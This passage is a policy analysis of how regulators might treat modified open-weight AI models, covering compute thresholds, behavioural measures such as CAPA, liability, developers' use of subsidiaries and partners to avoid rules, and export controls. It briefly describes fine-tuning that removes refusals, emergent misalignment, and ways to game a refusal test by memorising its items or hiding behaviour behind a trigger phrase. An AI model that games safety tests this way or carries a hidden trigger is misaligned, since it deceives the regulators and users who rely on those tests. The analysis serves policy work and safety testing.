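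These tests need a baseline. A recruitment tool has a stated purpose and a record of how well it performed when assessed, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose. For this reason, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, conclude that the high-risk test does not translate directly to such models. They also doubt that developers could plan for modifications in advance, because this would require calculating how far a given amount of fine-tuning could shift a model's behaviour. They know of no technique for doing so and do not expect one soon.

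### Measuring how far behaviour has moved

Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote their study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, but the study does not represent the Commission's position. In the Commission's guidelines, the one-third figure is only an indicator that a modification has significantly changed a model. The study proposes ways to measure the change itself.

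Their preferred method compares capability profiles. An evaluator gives the original and the modified model questions of known difficulty in four broad areas, estimates the level each model reaches in each area, and adds up the differences:

distance = sum, over the four areas, of the difference between the two models' levels, ignoring whether it is a gain or a loss

Here are some invented profiles for the running example.

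| Model | Attention and search | Comprehension and expression | Learning and abstraction | Quantitative and logical reasoning | Distance from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 0 |
| The student's, trained on harmless data | 4.0 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 0.1 |
| The student's, trained to stop refusing | 4.0 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 0.1 |
| The hobbyist's merge | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 0.6 |
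| The company's | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 1.4 |

Pacchiardi and colleagues chose a sum so that, if two people modify a model in turn and both push its abilities in the same direction, their two distances add up to the model's total distance from the original. A regulator could therefore detect a large change that several modifiers made in small steps, as long as it compared the latest version with the original and not with the version just before it.

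One of the student's two models now answers questions about chemical weapons, but both are the same distance from the base because refusing is a tendency, not an ability. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that a model's tendencies, and therefore its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same, but they leave measuring tendencies to future work. The distance also has no direction, so a rule based on it alone would treat removing a model's dangerous knowledge the same as adding to it, if both changes moved the model equally far.

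Their other method compares individual answers using Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement (CAPA), a measure Goel and colleagues introduced in 2025. An evaluator gives both models the same multiple-choice questions and records the probability each model assigns to each option. Suppose the original model assigns 70%, 20% and 10% to three options, and the modified model assigns them 50%, 40% and 10%. If the evaluator randomly drew one answer from each model using these probabilities, the two answers would match with probability 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.44. The average of this figure over all the questions is the observed agreement.

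Two good models agree often simply because both are usually right. CAPA therefore corrects for the agreement that one would expect from two unrelated models with the same accuracy:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 1 means the models always make the same choice, and 0 means they are no more alike than unrelated models. An evaluator who can't see the probabilities can use a simpler version that treats each model's chosen answer as certain.

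Suppose an evaluator uses the simpler version on the student's model after the model has stopped refusing. The evaluator gives it two tests, each with 100 four-option questions. One test covers general knowledge. In the other, each question is a dangerous request, the options are possible replies, and the correct reply is a refusal.

| | General knowledge | Dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, base model | 80 | 95 |
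| Correct answers, student's model | 79 | 15 |
| Questions on which both gave the same answer | 97 | 15 |
| Expected agreement | 64.6% | 15.7% |
| CAPA | 0.92 | −0.01 |

For general knowledge, unrelated models would both be right with probability 0.80 × 0.79. They would both choose the same one of the three wrong options with probability 0.20 × 0.21 ÷ 3. These add up to 0.646, so CAPA is (0.97 − 0.646) ÷ (1 − 0.646), or 0.92. The two models are nearly identical on general knowledge, but on dangerous requests they are as different as two unrelated models.

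CAPA can detect a change that the capability profile misses, but only if the evaluator chooses the right questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer profiles partly because they depend less on that choice, and partly because a general-purpose model is defined by its breadth. That is a good reason to use profiles when deciding whether a model is new, but for finding dangerous modifications, a narrow test of the relevant behaviour is more useful than a broad test that leaves it out.

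Pacchiardi and colleagues deliberately set no threshold for either measure. They regard the threshold as a policy choice, and they lacked data on how many modified models each possible threshold would cover. Even a clear measurement may not settle whether a modified system legally needs a new assessment. In an example from *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026), fine-tuning cut the rate at which a model recommended urgent care from 29.0% to 10.8%. Most people would call that serious, but the AI Act's definition of a substantial modification contains no number, so the decision remains a legal judgement.

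### Predicting the change without testing

Because testing every modified model may be "moderately burdensome", Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider indicators that are easier to measure and might predict how much a model's behaviour has changed. These include the modification's cost, its compute, the amount and variety of data, and the strength of the change, such as how many digits quantisation removes from each weight. The one-third rule uses compute. For quantisation, they consider only strength useful, because the process needs so little money, compute and data.

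They propose a way to find out whether any of these signs works:

1. Choose one method of modification, such as training an adapter, and list the quantities that describe it.
2. Design experiments that vary those quantities systematically.
3. Run the experiments on several models.
4. Measure the distance between each model's capability profile before and after.
5. If the quantities predict the distance well enough, convert the chosen limit on distance into a limit on those quantities.

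Their example is to quantise three older models (GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B) to 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight and measure how much each one changes. Regulators could concentrate on the few methods that account for most modified models. Once they had tested these methods, a hobbyist could look up the result in a table, which would be cheap and very predictable.

This could work well for quantisation, because the process is much the same whoever carries it out. It is less promising for fine-tuning, because the result depends on what the data contains. The student's harmless and harmful data sets could have the same number of tokens and take the same compute, so no limit on those quantities could separate them. The emergent misalignment experiments, which compared training on secure and insecure code, are a real example. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise part of this problem when they point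 out that removing a skill is much easier than adding one.

The protocol also measures capability profiles, which don't capture changes in refusals, so a limit derived from it would miss them too. The alterations considered don't include merging, the method for which compute fails most completely as a measure.

### Compute plus a review of consequences

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning* (2025), keep the one-third rule but add a second way to become a provider. They consider two simpler approaches first. If every fine-tuned model counted as substantially modified until tests proved otherwise, small firms would face too much work. If only compute mattered, small changes with serious effects would escape. Under their "compute and consequence scanning" test, a modifier becomes a provider by crossing the one-third line or if a structured review finds a major new risk. (Their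 account of the compute line follows the Commission's April 2025 draft, but the idea works equally well with the final version.)

The review draws on failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers use to list the ways a product could fail and rank them by how severe, likely and hard to detect they are. The modifier considers everyone the change might affect and what could go wrong for them. Hacker and Holweg apply the test to many kinds of change.

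| Change | Is the modifier a provider? |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on carefully selected industrial data | Usually not |
| Fine-tuning on hate speech or heavily biased data | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on news reports that accuse named people of misconduct | Yes, because the model may make false accusations |
| Editing the weights to remove refusals | Yes |
| Further training on human or AI feedback | Yes, unless tests show that the risks are stable |
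| Letting the model search an ordinary company archive | Usually not |
| Letting the model search a nuclear regulator's files | Yes, if the review finds a major risk |

A modifier who increases an ordinary risk, such as false accusations, would take on a provider's ordinary duties. The duties for systemic-risk models would apply only if the change affected a systemic risk. Even so, Hacker and Holweg think the law's choice between full duties and none is too crude. They want legislators to require a proportionate risk evaluation before release for substantial changes, and internal review and documentation for minor ones.

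The test also covers changes that leave the weights alone. This closes a loophole described in *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), where a firm could steer a model with prompts instead of fine-tuning it, get the same effect, and argue that it had made no substantial modification. But the wider scope creates a new difficulty if, as *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* proposes, a model means only the trained weights and their architecture, and everything added around them belongs to the system. A firm that connected a model to a nuclear archive would then become the provider of a model it had never changed. Hacker and Holweg limit the problem by reserving this outcome for potentially catastrophic cases. If a model gives a factory worker dangerous advice from an outdated manual, they would leave the matter to liability law and the rules for high-risk systems.

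Existing law does not clearly contain the second half of the test. Hacker and Holweg derive it by analogy from the AI Act's rule for high-risk systems, with support from Recital 109. They recommend that the Commission clarify the law through a binding act. The Commission has since said that it expects modifiers to become providers only above the one-third threshold, so for now Hacker and Holweg's test is better understood as a proposal.

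A review costs much less than an evaluation, and an honest modifier who has chosen dangerous data would probably recognise the danger. Accidental changes are harder to catch with a review. Hacker and Holweg cite emergent misalignment as a reason not to exempt small fine-tuning runs, but a review of the data would probably have missed it. Someone who read the flawed coding exercises might have predicted that the model would write insecure code, but not that it would express hostility to humanity on unrelated subjects. The review would need to include at least some testing to catch such changes.

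It is also fairly unpredictable, because two careful people could disagree about whether a risk is major. And it is easy to game, because the modifier reviews their own work. A written record helps a little, because if something goes wrong, an investigator can compare what the modifier wrote with what they knew.

They also argue that anyone who puts their own name on a general-purpose model should count as its provider, as already happens with high-risk systems, though a made-up name such as "UnicornGPT" would avoid this. This rule would be even less predictable, because model hubs put the publisher's username in front of every model's name. It might apply to a hobbyist who uses their real name but not to an anonymous one.

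### Registers and joint testing

Hacker and Holweg also want to make it easier to tell which developer caused a problem. Original developers would voluntarily deposit an unmodified copy of each model in a public repository. If a developer did not, and someone later suffered harm, a court would presume the original model was at fault until the developer showed otherwise. This presumption would need new legislation. A separate voluntary register would record the main features of modified models.

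The original developer would run standard tests on the base model, and the modifier would repeat them on the modified version and examine the differences. Suppose a modified chatbot that assesses people for car insurance discriminates against some of them. The original developer is responsible if the base model does the same. Otherwise, the cause must lie in the modification.

This comparison works well for a fault that fine-tuning introduces, but less well for one that it uncovers. If the student's model explains how to make a nerve agent and the base model refuses, the student gets all the blame under this comparison. But the base model already had the knowledge, and its developer could have learned from a cheap experiment that fine-tuning would make the model share it. Hacker and Holweg accept that liability law can hold a manufacturer responsible for foreseeable alterations. A fairer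 comparison would also test the base model with its refusals deliberately removed, to record what the original developer's published model could do without its safeguards.

They suggest a shorter procedure for small firms that mainly customise existing models. It consists of the consequence review, established codes of conduct and documentation from templates. Being small would not reduce a firm's liability for harm. Someone like the student could realistically follow this procedure, but a template only helps people record what they already know.

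### Duties on original developers first

Williams and colleagues compare regulating modifiers directly, requiring original developers to reduce the risks from modification, and relying on liability law and voluntary guidance. Their starting question is broader than when a modifier becomes a provider.

If modifiers had duties of their own, a regulator could act against the person who made a dangerous change. Even with light duties, such as registration, regulators would learn who modifies models and how. But the law would then apply to a large and varied group, many of whom could not afford to comply, and some would ignore it if they expected no enforcement. The quality of safety work might also fall, because few people are qualified to write or check a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use).

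Duties on original developers avoid most of this. Hacker and Holweg use a similar argument from economics about models that write code. They say the law should put a duty on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, which is usually the original developer rather than the many firms downstream.

That argument is weaker for open-weight models, because the original developer loses many of its options. Williams and colleagues list measures such as vetting customers before they fine-tune a model, limiting how much they can change, monitoring for lost safeguards and revoking access. A developer needs control of the model to do any of these, and the researchers acknowledge that many would be impractical for open models.

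An open-weight developer can still try hostile modifications before release, tell modifiers which changes are risky, and leave a "buffer" below the level of capability considered unacceptable. For example, if a regulator considered a score of 50% on a test of weapons knowledge unacceptable, a developer might decline to publish any model that scored above 35%, to allow for later improvement. Choosing the size of the buffer is difficult. Davidson and colleagues found that cheap techniques often improved models as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, so a small buffer might not last long. Original developers could also evade a regime that covered only them, for instance by having a subsidiary do the risky fine-tuning.

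Liability law already applies to everyone, places little burden on careful modifiers, and can deal with dangers that legislators did not foresee. But Williams and colleagues point out that injured people may struggle to prove that a developer was careless and that this caused the harm, and that courts adapt slowly. Liability is also a weak deterrent to someone who could never pay for the damage, such as a student who helped cause a catastrophe.

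The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2026, makes some of these cases easier. According to Hacker and Holweg, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and makes it available on the market counts as its manufacturer. The directive covers death, injury and damage to consumers' property or data, but not defamation or most discrimination. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it would rarely apply to hobbyists.

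Williams and colleagues recommend guidance now for both original developers and modifiers, and duties on original developers whenever legislators start regulating their models. Meanwhile, they want governments to investigate whether modified models have caused harm, and to regulate modifiers only if the evidence supports it. This order is sensible, but harm is so hard to trace to a modified model that a regulator waiting for proof might never act, even if the harm is real. Investigators would have a better chance of tracing it if modifiers of the most capable models had to keep basic records from the start.

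### When a modifier would have duties

Williams and colleagues also sketch a rule for regulating modifiers, should it prove necessary. They want a trigger that tracks risk, is easy to measure, is difficult to game and doesn't cover too many people. A modifier would have duties only if the law already regulated the base model and at least one of these conditions applied:

- The modifier intentionally or knowingly altered the model's safeguards in a significant way.
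- The modifier had some other reason to believe that the change could create an unacceptable risk.

A regulator could specify what counts as a reason, such as a warning from the original developer, much better performance on tasks relevant to dangerous uses, or a large amount of compute. Williams and colleagues suggest that the compute figure could start at 10% of the threshold that brings original developers under the law, which would be 10^24 FLOP for systemic-risk models in the EU.

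The modifier would have to register with an authority and describe the base model, the changes and the intended use. They would also have to show that the risk was still acceptable or that they had reduced it, perhaps by adding safeguards or restricting where the model runs. These measures would do little for open weights, because people who download the model could remove the safeguards and run it anywhere. A modifier who wanted to publish the weights would therefore usually have to show that the model was acceptably safe without any safeguards.

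Williams and colleagues suggest exempting modifiers when the original developer has demonstrated that its model cannot pose an unacceptable risk even with the safeguards removed. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss are the kind of evidence this would require. One good test by a company could exempt thousands of modifiers from any duty, and developers who want people to build on their models would have a reason to do the test well. The exemption would need an expiry date or a review, because such a test can become outdated.

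### The student, the hobbyist and the company

The student's result depends on the data, and also on whether they notice what it has done.

| Publisher | Behavioural measures | Compute and consequence scanning | Williams and colleagues' trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student, harmless data, refusals intact | Little change | Not a provider | No duties |
| The student, harmless data, refusals weakened by accident | Change appears only in a test of refusals | Not a provider, unless the review includes such a test | No duties if the student doesn't know |
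| The student, data chosen to remove refusals | Change appears only in a test of refusals | Provider of a systemic-risk model | Must register and justify the risk |
| The hobbyist | Impossible to predict without testing | Depends on what the review finds | Duties only with knowledge or a warning |
| The company | Probably a large change | Probably a provider | Probably has duties, because of its compute |

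(The middle column assumes that the student and the hobbyist publish as part of a commercial activity. Otherwise the EU's duties would not apply to them.)

All three approaches deal with the company better than the one-third rule does. Its modification uses 3.6×10^25 FLOP, which is 36 times the limit that Williams and colleagues suggest, and Hacker and Holweg treat large-scale retraining with broad effects as a substantial modification. The company also has the staff and money to test its model. If it became a provider, it would have to meet a provider's obligations even if it kept the model for its own use, because the AI Act's exemption for internal use does not cover systemic-risk models.

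A hobbyist who merges two models and sees that one is labelled "uncensored" has clearly been warned. Without such a label, they may not know that one of the models has lost its safeguards, and merging involves no new training data that they could review.

A trigger based on knowledge is meant to spare innocent people, but it also gives them a reason not to test their models. Suppose the student has fine-tuned the model on ordinary instructions and weakened its refusals by accident. They would have to register and justify the risk if they discovered this by testing the model before publishing it, but they would have no duties if they didn't test it.

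Legislators could remove that incentive by requiring anyone who modifies a regulated model to test its refusals. This is one of the few useful tests that small publishers can afford. Qi and colleagues measured lost refusals with 330 harmful requests. If each request and its answer together came to 1,000 tokens, the example model, with 400 billion parameters, would need about 2.6×10^17 FLOP to answer them. That costs around 55 cents at the H100 prices used earlier. Chips are less efficient at generating text than at training, but even at ten times that price the test would cost less than $6, compared with the $100 the student has already spent on training. Another model could mark most of the answers.

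The student still couldn't judge whether the answers would help someone make a weapon. The original developer can, because it has specialists and can study a version of its model that doesn't refuse requests. If the developer published its conclusion, the student would only need to check whether the modification had removed the refusals.

A dishonest modifier could defeat the test by training a model to refuse the 330 published requests and answer everything else, or by hiding the bad behaviour behind a trigger phrase. An anonymous modifier could skip the test. The test is for people who would want to know that their model had become unsafe, and judging by the Alpaca experiment, there are probably many such people.

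### Lists and cumulative changes

Small publishers would also benefit from examples of what counts as a substantial modification. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank by the information systems researcher Daniel Schnurr, recommends that the AI Office publish lists of changes that do and do not count. European medical-device regulators already publish such lists for software. The report mainly covers high-risk systems, but the method would suit open-weight models. The list of changes that do not count might include conversion to another file format, and the list of those that do might include editing the weights to suppress refusals. Fine-tuning on ordinary data would be harder to place, but it could be listed as not counting if the modifier tests whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

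CERRE also warns that too broad a definition would discourage people from improving their systems, so it wants routine updates to stay outside the rules. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the members that gave the series support or input, and companies like these would benefit from a narrow definition. The concern is still reasonable, because a developer who fears a new assessment may leave a known fault in place.

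Many small updates can add up to a large change, so CERRE suggests that the AI Office could require a periodic check of their combined effect. Such a check is straightforward when one company makes all the updates, but in a chain of open models, each change may have a different author and nobody may know the full history.

However, a modifier can measure the combined effect without knowing that history, because the original weights are usually still public. They can download the last version that anyone properly assessed, run the same tests on it and on their own model, and compare the results. If the original developer has withdrawn the files, the modifier would need a copy from someone else or from the repository that Hacker and Holweg propose.

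## Releasing through subsidiaries, partners and foreign publishers

Legislators tend to write a release mandate as if the same developer trains and publishes a model. A developer wanting to avoid the mandate could share the training with a partner, so that neither did enough training to have duties under it. It could also leave publication to someone the law exempts or no authority can reach.

No regulator or court has publicly found that an AI developer did either of these things to escape a duty. This is weak evidence that nobody does, because the duties are new. The European Commission could not fine model providers until August 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect only in January 2027. Some developers have excluded whole regions from their licences, and people have re-uploaded models after a hub removed them. The other arrangements described here are hypothetical.

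### Splitting the training compute

Suppose a developer trains a model with 9×10^24 FLOP, a little under the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25, and publishes the weights. A partner then trains it with another 2×10^24 FLOP and publishes the result. The modified model's total training compute is 1.1×10^25 FLOP, which is above the systemic-risk threshold, but the partner added only 22% to the original compute, which is below the one-third threshold.

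The AI Office addressed this in its consultation draft of April 2025. The draft would have presumed that a modifier was the provider of a systemic-risk model if the compute used for the base model and the modification together exceeded 10^25 FLOP, and if the modifier knew the base model's compute or could reasonably be expected to know it. The AI Office reasoned that nobody has to assess a base model for systemic risk if it is below the threshold, so nobody would assess the final model unless the modifier did.

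Microsoft opposed the rule in *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*. Its German subsidiary sent papers to Germany's economics ministry in June 2025, according to Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register. Microsoft's best argument was that the rule could catch modifiers who change very little. If a base model had used 9.99×10^24 FLOP, a small firm could have become a systemic-risk provider by adding 2×10^22, which costs about $42,000 at the H100 prices used earlier. Microsoft also expected developers to skip minor safety training if it would take a model over the threshold. Its objection that modifiers may not know the base model's compute was weaker, because the draft already excused those who couldn't be expected to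 know it.

The European Commission left the rule out of its final guidelines. The table shows who would have duties for the modified model in this example.

| Who does the extra training | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, or someone working on its behalf | The developer, for a systemic-risk model | The developer, for a systemic-risk model |
| An independent partner who knows the base compute | The partner, for a systemic-risk model | Nobody |
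| An independent partner who cannot find out or estimate it | The partner, with ordinary duties | The partner, with at least ordinary duties |

The last row follows from the fallback threshold, which is 3.3×10^22 FLOP for a base model without systemic risk. The partner used 60 times that. Under the final guidelines, a partner that knows the base model's compute is therefore better off than one that doesn't, which is the reverse of the draft.

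The sum has not disappeared entirely. When a provider works out its model's cumulative compute, it must include the training of any existing weights it started from. If the partner had used 3.1×10^24 FLOP, just over a third of the original, it would have become the provider of a model with 1.21×10^25 FLOP, which the Act presumes to carry systemic risk. The gap therefore covers a fairly narrow range of base models:

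largest total without a new provider = base compute × 4/3

This total exceeds 10^25 FLOP only if the base model took more than 7.5×10^24 FLOP to train. Because the base model must be under 10^25 FLOP, one modifier can't raise the total above about 1.33×10^25 FLOP without becoming a provider.

The AI Office was right that there was a gap, but its rule covered too many people. A better version would add the compute together and apply only to modifiers who contributed at least a tenth of the total. The partner, which contributed 18%, would have to assess the model, while the firm that spent $42,000 would not. Developers could also do minor safety training on someone else's model without taking on new duties.

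### Several modifiers in a row

Three companies could each add 25% of the original compute to the same model, one after another. None would cross the one-third threshold, but the final version would have had 75% more training compute than the original. The total could be higher if "original model" means the version each company downloaded, because the amount each could add would grow with every round. If each added just under a third, the model would have had about (4/3)³, or 2.4 times, its original training compute after three rounds.

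For the simpler case of one company that modifies a model repeatedly, Orrick advises keeping a running total of the compute used, because the Commission stresses responsibility over a model's whole life and counts training compute cumulatively in other parts of the guidelines. A company that did four rounds of 10% each would have little excuse for treating them as separate modifications.

Adding up the work of unconnected companies is harder to justify. If the duty fell on whoever took the total past a third, the second company in this example would have to assess the model even though it did no more work than the first. In a chain of 16%, 17% and 1%, the duty would fall on the company that added 1%. A minimum contribution would help here too, but it would let a long chain of companies making small changes escape the duty.

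An authority can total the compute added across successive versions of a model only if modifiers publish their figures. The most useful first step would be to require each modifier to state which version it started from and how much compute it added. The authority could then use the total to decide whether to test the latest version itself.

For very large models, this problem is still mostly theoretical. Adding 25% to the example base model's training compute of 1.2×10^26 FLOP would cost about $62 million. Few companies spend that much on someone else's model, and those that do are easy to find. For a model trained with 10^23 FLOP, a 25% addition costs about $52,000, so long chains are more likely, but only a provider's ordinary duties are at stake.

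### Subsidiaries and investors

In the EU, releasing a model through a subsidiary does little to help a developer avoid its duties, because these depend on the model and not on the size of its publisher. A developer also can't avoid them just by handing the finished model to another company to publish, because supplying a model commercially to one other company in the EU places it on the market, even if the developer only copies it onto that company's machines. When several organisations build a model together, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider.

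Releasing a model through a subsidiary might still reduce the penalty, because the maximum fine rises with the provider's worldwide turnover. If the Commission could count only the subsidiary's turnover, a subsidiary with no revenue could be fined at most €15 million and might be unable to pay even that. Legislators could prevent this by basing the fine on the corporate group's turnover and making the parent company liable for it.

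Williams and colleagues raise the possibility that a developer could gain more by leaving only the riskiest training to a subsidiary. The parent company might publish a model with modest hacking skills. Its subsidiary would then briefly train the model on cyber tasks, publish the result and claim to be an outside modifier below the one-third threshold.

The Commission counts work done "on behalf of" the original provider as the provider's own. The guidelines don't define the phrase, but they suggest that control of the weights may be important in deciding who made a modification. Control is a useful test when a customer fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's paid service, but less so once the weights are public, because everyone controls their own copy. Better evidence would then be who paid for the training, who supplied the data, who chose when to publish, and whether the modifier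 received the weights before the public did.

In the United States, SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act count the revenue of a developer's affiliates, including its parent company, so a company can't avoid the revenue threshold by moving a model into a subsidiary with no sales. But these clauses don't add up affiliates' compute. If one subsidiary trains a model with 8×10^25 FLOP and a sister company adds 3×10^25, together they exceed the 10^26 threshold, but neither does so alone. A court might treat them as one developer, and a legislature could remove the doubt by counting affiliates' compute as well.

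Affiliate rules also depend on what counts as control. A technology company might own 40% of a start-up, provide all its chips and hold the exclusive right to sell its models. If the start-up's other shareholders could outvote the company, the company might not be an affiliate, and its revenue would not count. A broader rule would attribute the model to anyone who paid for most of the training, could block its release or was entitled to most of the profit. This rule would cover the technology company, but regulators would have to read private contracts, and lawyers would dispute the results.

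A fixed ownership percentage is easier to apply because anyone can check it if the ownership records are accurate. In September 2025, the US Commerce Department extended its export blacklist to companies at least 50% owned by blacklisted firms, though it suspended the change in November. However, an investor can avoid such a rule by keeping its stake at 49%.

### Universities, buyers and contracts

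A company could exploit New York's exemption for universities by giving a university the chips and data to train a frontier model, sending some of its staff to help, and letting the university publish the weights. The exemption applies only "to the extent" that the work is academic research, so the state could argue that the project was partly commercial. A clearer rule would withdraw the exemption when a company supplied most of the compute or received the model before everyone else.

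A developer could also sell the model. The transfer clause in the 2025 text of the RAISE Act would have passed the developer's duties to the buyer. That makes sense if the buyer is a large company that intends to keep improving the model. But if the buyer is a new company with no money or staff, the seller is freed of its duties and the buyer can't perform them. Legislators could keep the seller responsible until the buyer shows it has the staff and money to comply. They could also disregard any sale to a company that the seller funds.

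In its paper on the EU guidelines, Microsoft asked that model developers and the platforms that offer their models be allowed to agree by contract which of them is the provider. This could suit a platform that knows its customers better than a small developer does. But without conditions, the two could choose whichever company had less to lose. The law would need a limit on contract terms that shift liability, like the one in SB 1047.

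All these remedies rely on a connection between the parties. If a developer publishes a model trained with 9×10^24 FLOP and a stranger adds 2×10^24 FLOP, no payment, shared owner or contract connects them. The developer may have expected or even hoped for this, but the stranger was not working for the developer. A public prize for the best modified version would be a harder case, because the developer pays for the result without choosing who produces it.

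If a model's original developer and whoever modifies it are truly unrelated, legislators can deal with them only through rules that don't depend on their relationship. One such rule, proposed by the AI Office, adds up the compute both used. Another requires the original developer, before publishing the weights, to test what others could turn its model into. The second rule works whether the modifier is a subsidiary, a partner or unrelated, so it also leaves developers with less to gain from hiding their ties to a modifier.

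### Models that exclude the EU

If a developer outside the EU supplies a model to another non-EU company, which builds it into a product and sells the product in the EU, the Commission treats the model as placed on the EU market and the original developer as its provider. But if the developer has excluded the model's distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including its use in products meant for the EU, the company that built the product becomes the model's provider instead.

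Some model licences already exclude certain regions. Meta's terms for its multimodal Llama 4 models grant no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there. Tencent's licences for several of its Hunyuan models exclude the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. A company may lawfully stay out of a market, so these exclusions don't prove evasion. When Meta first withheld its multimodal models from Europe in 2024, it blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment, and its concerns included privacy law.

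Meta's exclusion may not be broad enough to satisfy the Commission. It doesn't apply to the end users of a product that contains the model, so an American company can build a product on Llama 4 and sell it to Europeans. Meta has therefore not clearly excluded the model's use in the EU and would probably remain the provider.

Where an exclusion is complete, the product's maker will find it almost impossible to comply. Suppose a firm in Lyon builds a customer-service tool on a systemic-risk model whose licence excludes Europe. The rule would treat the firm as the model's provider, so it would have to summarise training data it has never seen and assess the risks of a model someone else trained. It would also breach the licence. In practice the rule serves mostly as a warning not to use such models, and it is unlikely to lead to anyone testing one.

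European companies that use a derivative may not know that the original developer excluded the EU, because derivatives don't always keep the original licence terms. A French company could download a mislabelled version, for example, without knowing about the exclusion. The Commission could reduce this risk by publishing a list of large models whose developers have excluded the EU, which would be short enough to maintain.

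### American export controls

A government can use export controls instead of a release mandate, requiring a licence before a technology leaves the country. The United States has generally not applied such controls to published information. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that controlled exports of advanced chips and the weights of certain closed AI models. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises the rule's broad exclusion for models with public weights. Under this exclusion, a developer could have avoided needing a licence by publishing the model's weights.

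This exclusion would also have covered a derivative whose maker published the weights. If a company trained an open model further and kept the new weights private, the exclusion alone would not have covered the resulting model. Its status under the rule would have depended on how the rule counted the training that the open model had already received. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, so exporters never had to work this out.

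There are good reasons not to apply export controls to published weights. An exporter can't keep a file from foreigners when anyone can download it, and in the United States, restricting publication raises free speech questions. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish, so export controls can work only at particular chokepoints. An obvious chokepoint is the moment before publication, when a single identifiable company still has the files.

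According to Khawam, the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June 2026 that it needed a licence to export its closed models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers worldwide. It could not have done this if it had published the weights, because it would not have controlled other people's copies.

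Some American officials have also suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for what they allege was distillation from American ones. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* opposes a ban but argues that open models should be subject to the same duties to reduce risk as closed ones. An American ban could stop companies from hosting a Chinese model, but people who had already downloaded it would still have their copies. It would also be unclear whether a derivative made in the United States from Chinese weights counted as a Chinese model.

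### China's draft export rules

Most new derivatives of language models descend from Chinese models, so China's rules could matter more than anything the EU or the United States does about foreign developers. On 16 October 2026, the Chinese commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. According to the commerce ministry's notice (商务部, 2026), 23 of them are in AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The public could comment until 15 November.

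The notice excludes from the controls any technology already in the public domain, whether through open-source release or academic papers. The new list would therefore not restrict a developer in another country who modifies existing Qwen weights. The notice does not expressly mention derivatives.

First releases are treated differently. The Xinhua report *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) quotes a ministry spokesman as saying that open-sourcing AI technology would qualify for automatic licensing. Exporters would apply and could go ahead essentially at once. The ministry would know who was publishing what, but it would not test the model or impose a waiting period under this procedure.

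The way a company offers a restricted model to foreigners also matters.

| How foreigners get the model | Treatment under the draft, according to the ministry |
|---|---|
| Someone has already published the technology | Outside the controls |
| A developer releases it as open source | Automatic licensing |
| A developer installs it on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licensing may be available |
| A developer installs it locally abroad in other ways | An export that needs a licence |
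| Foreigners use it through an API, an app or a website | Not an export of the model's technology |

Oddly, publishing a model worldwide would be easier than installing it for one foreign customer. The ministry presents this as support for open-source development. A developer could exploit the difference by publishing the weights and letting the customer install them, though its competitors would get them too.

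Automatic licensing may not cover the most dangerous technologies. Xinhua lists AI-driven generation of malicious code among the proposed prohibitions, and AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities among the restrictions. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) adds that China would prohibit exporting the core technology of large models trained on important and sensitive national data. A prohibited technology presumably can't qualify for any licence. A general model with strong hacking skills, such as GLM-5.3, is harder to classify because it could count as either prohibited or restricted.

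Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they export any of the listed technologies. They must also register if the technology's owner or "actual controller" becomes a foreign entity. This second requirement covers moving the company abroad instead of the model, which the affiliate rules in California and New York don't address. Including the actual controller is useful because the registered owner may not be the one in control, but officials still have to find out who is.

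### What model hubs can check

Almost every route described above ends with someone uploading files, usually to one of a few hubs, so a legislature could give hubs some duties of their own.

The model hub Hugging Face already scans uploads for malware and lets publishers restrict who may download a model. A hub could also require uploaders to state the parent model, how much compute they added and who paid for it. Software that traces a model's ancestry could flag false answers about the parent, unless the model was distilled, but it could not show who paid for the training.

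Testing looks affordable, at least for refusals. If a hub received 2,000 models a day, running the $6 refusal test on each would cost at most $12,000 a day, or about $4.4 million a year, even if all were as large as the example base model. Most uploads are much smaller, so the actual computing cost would be far lower.

The results would need careful interpretation, since some models fail because their developers never trained them to refuse anything, and many of those are too weak to be dangerous. The hub would also have to attach each adapter to its base model before testing it. Modifiers could cheat the test as easily as when they run it themselves.

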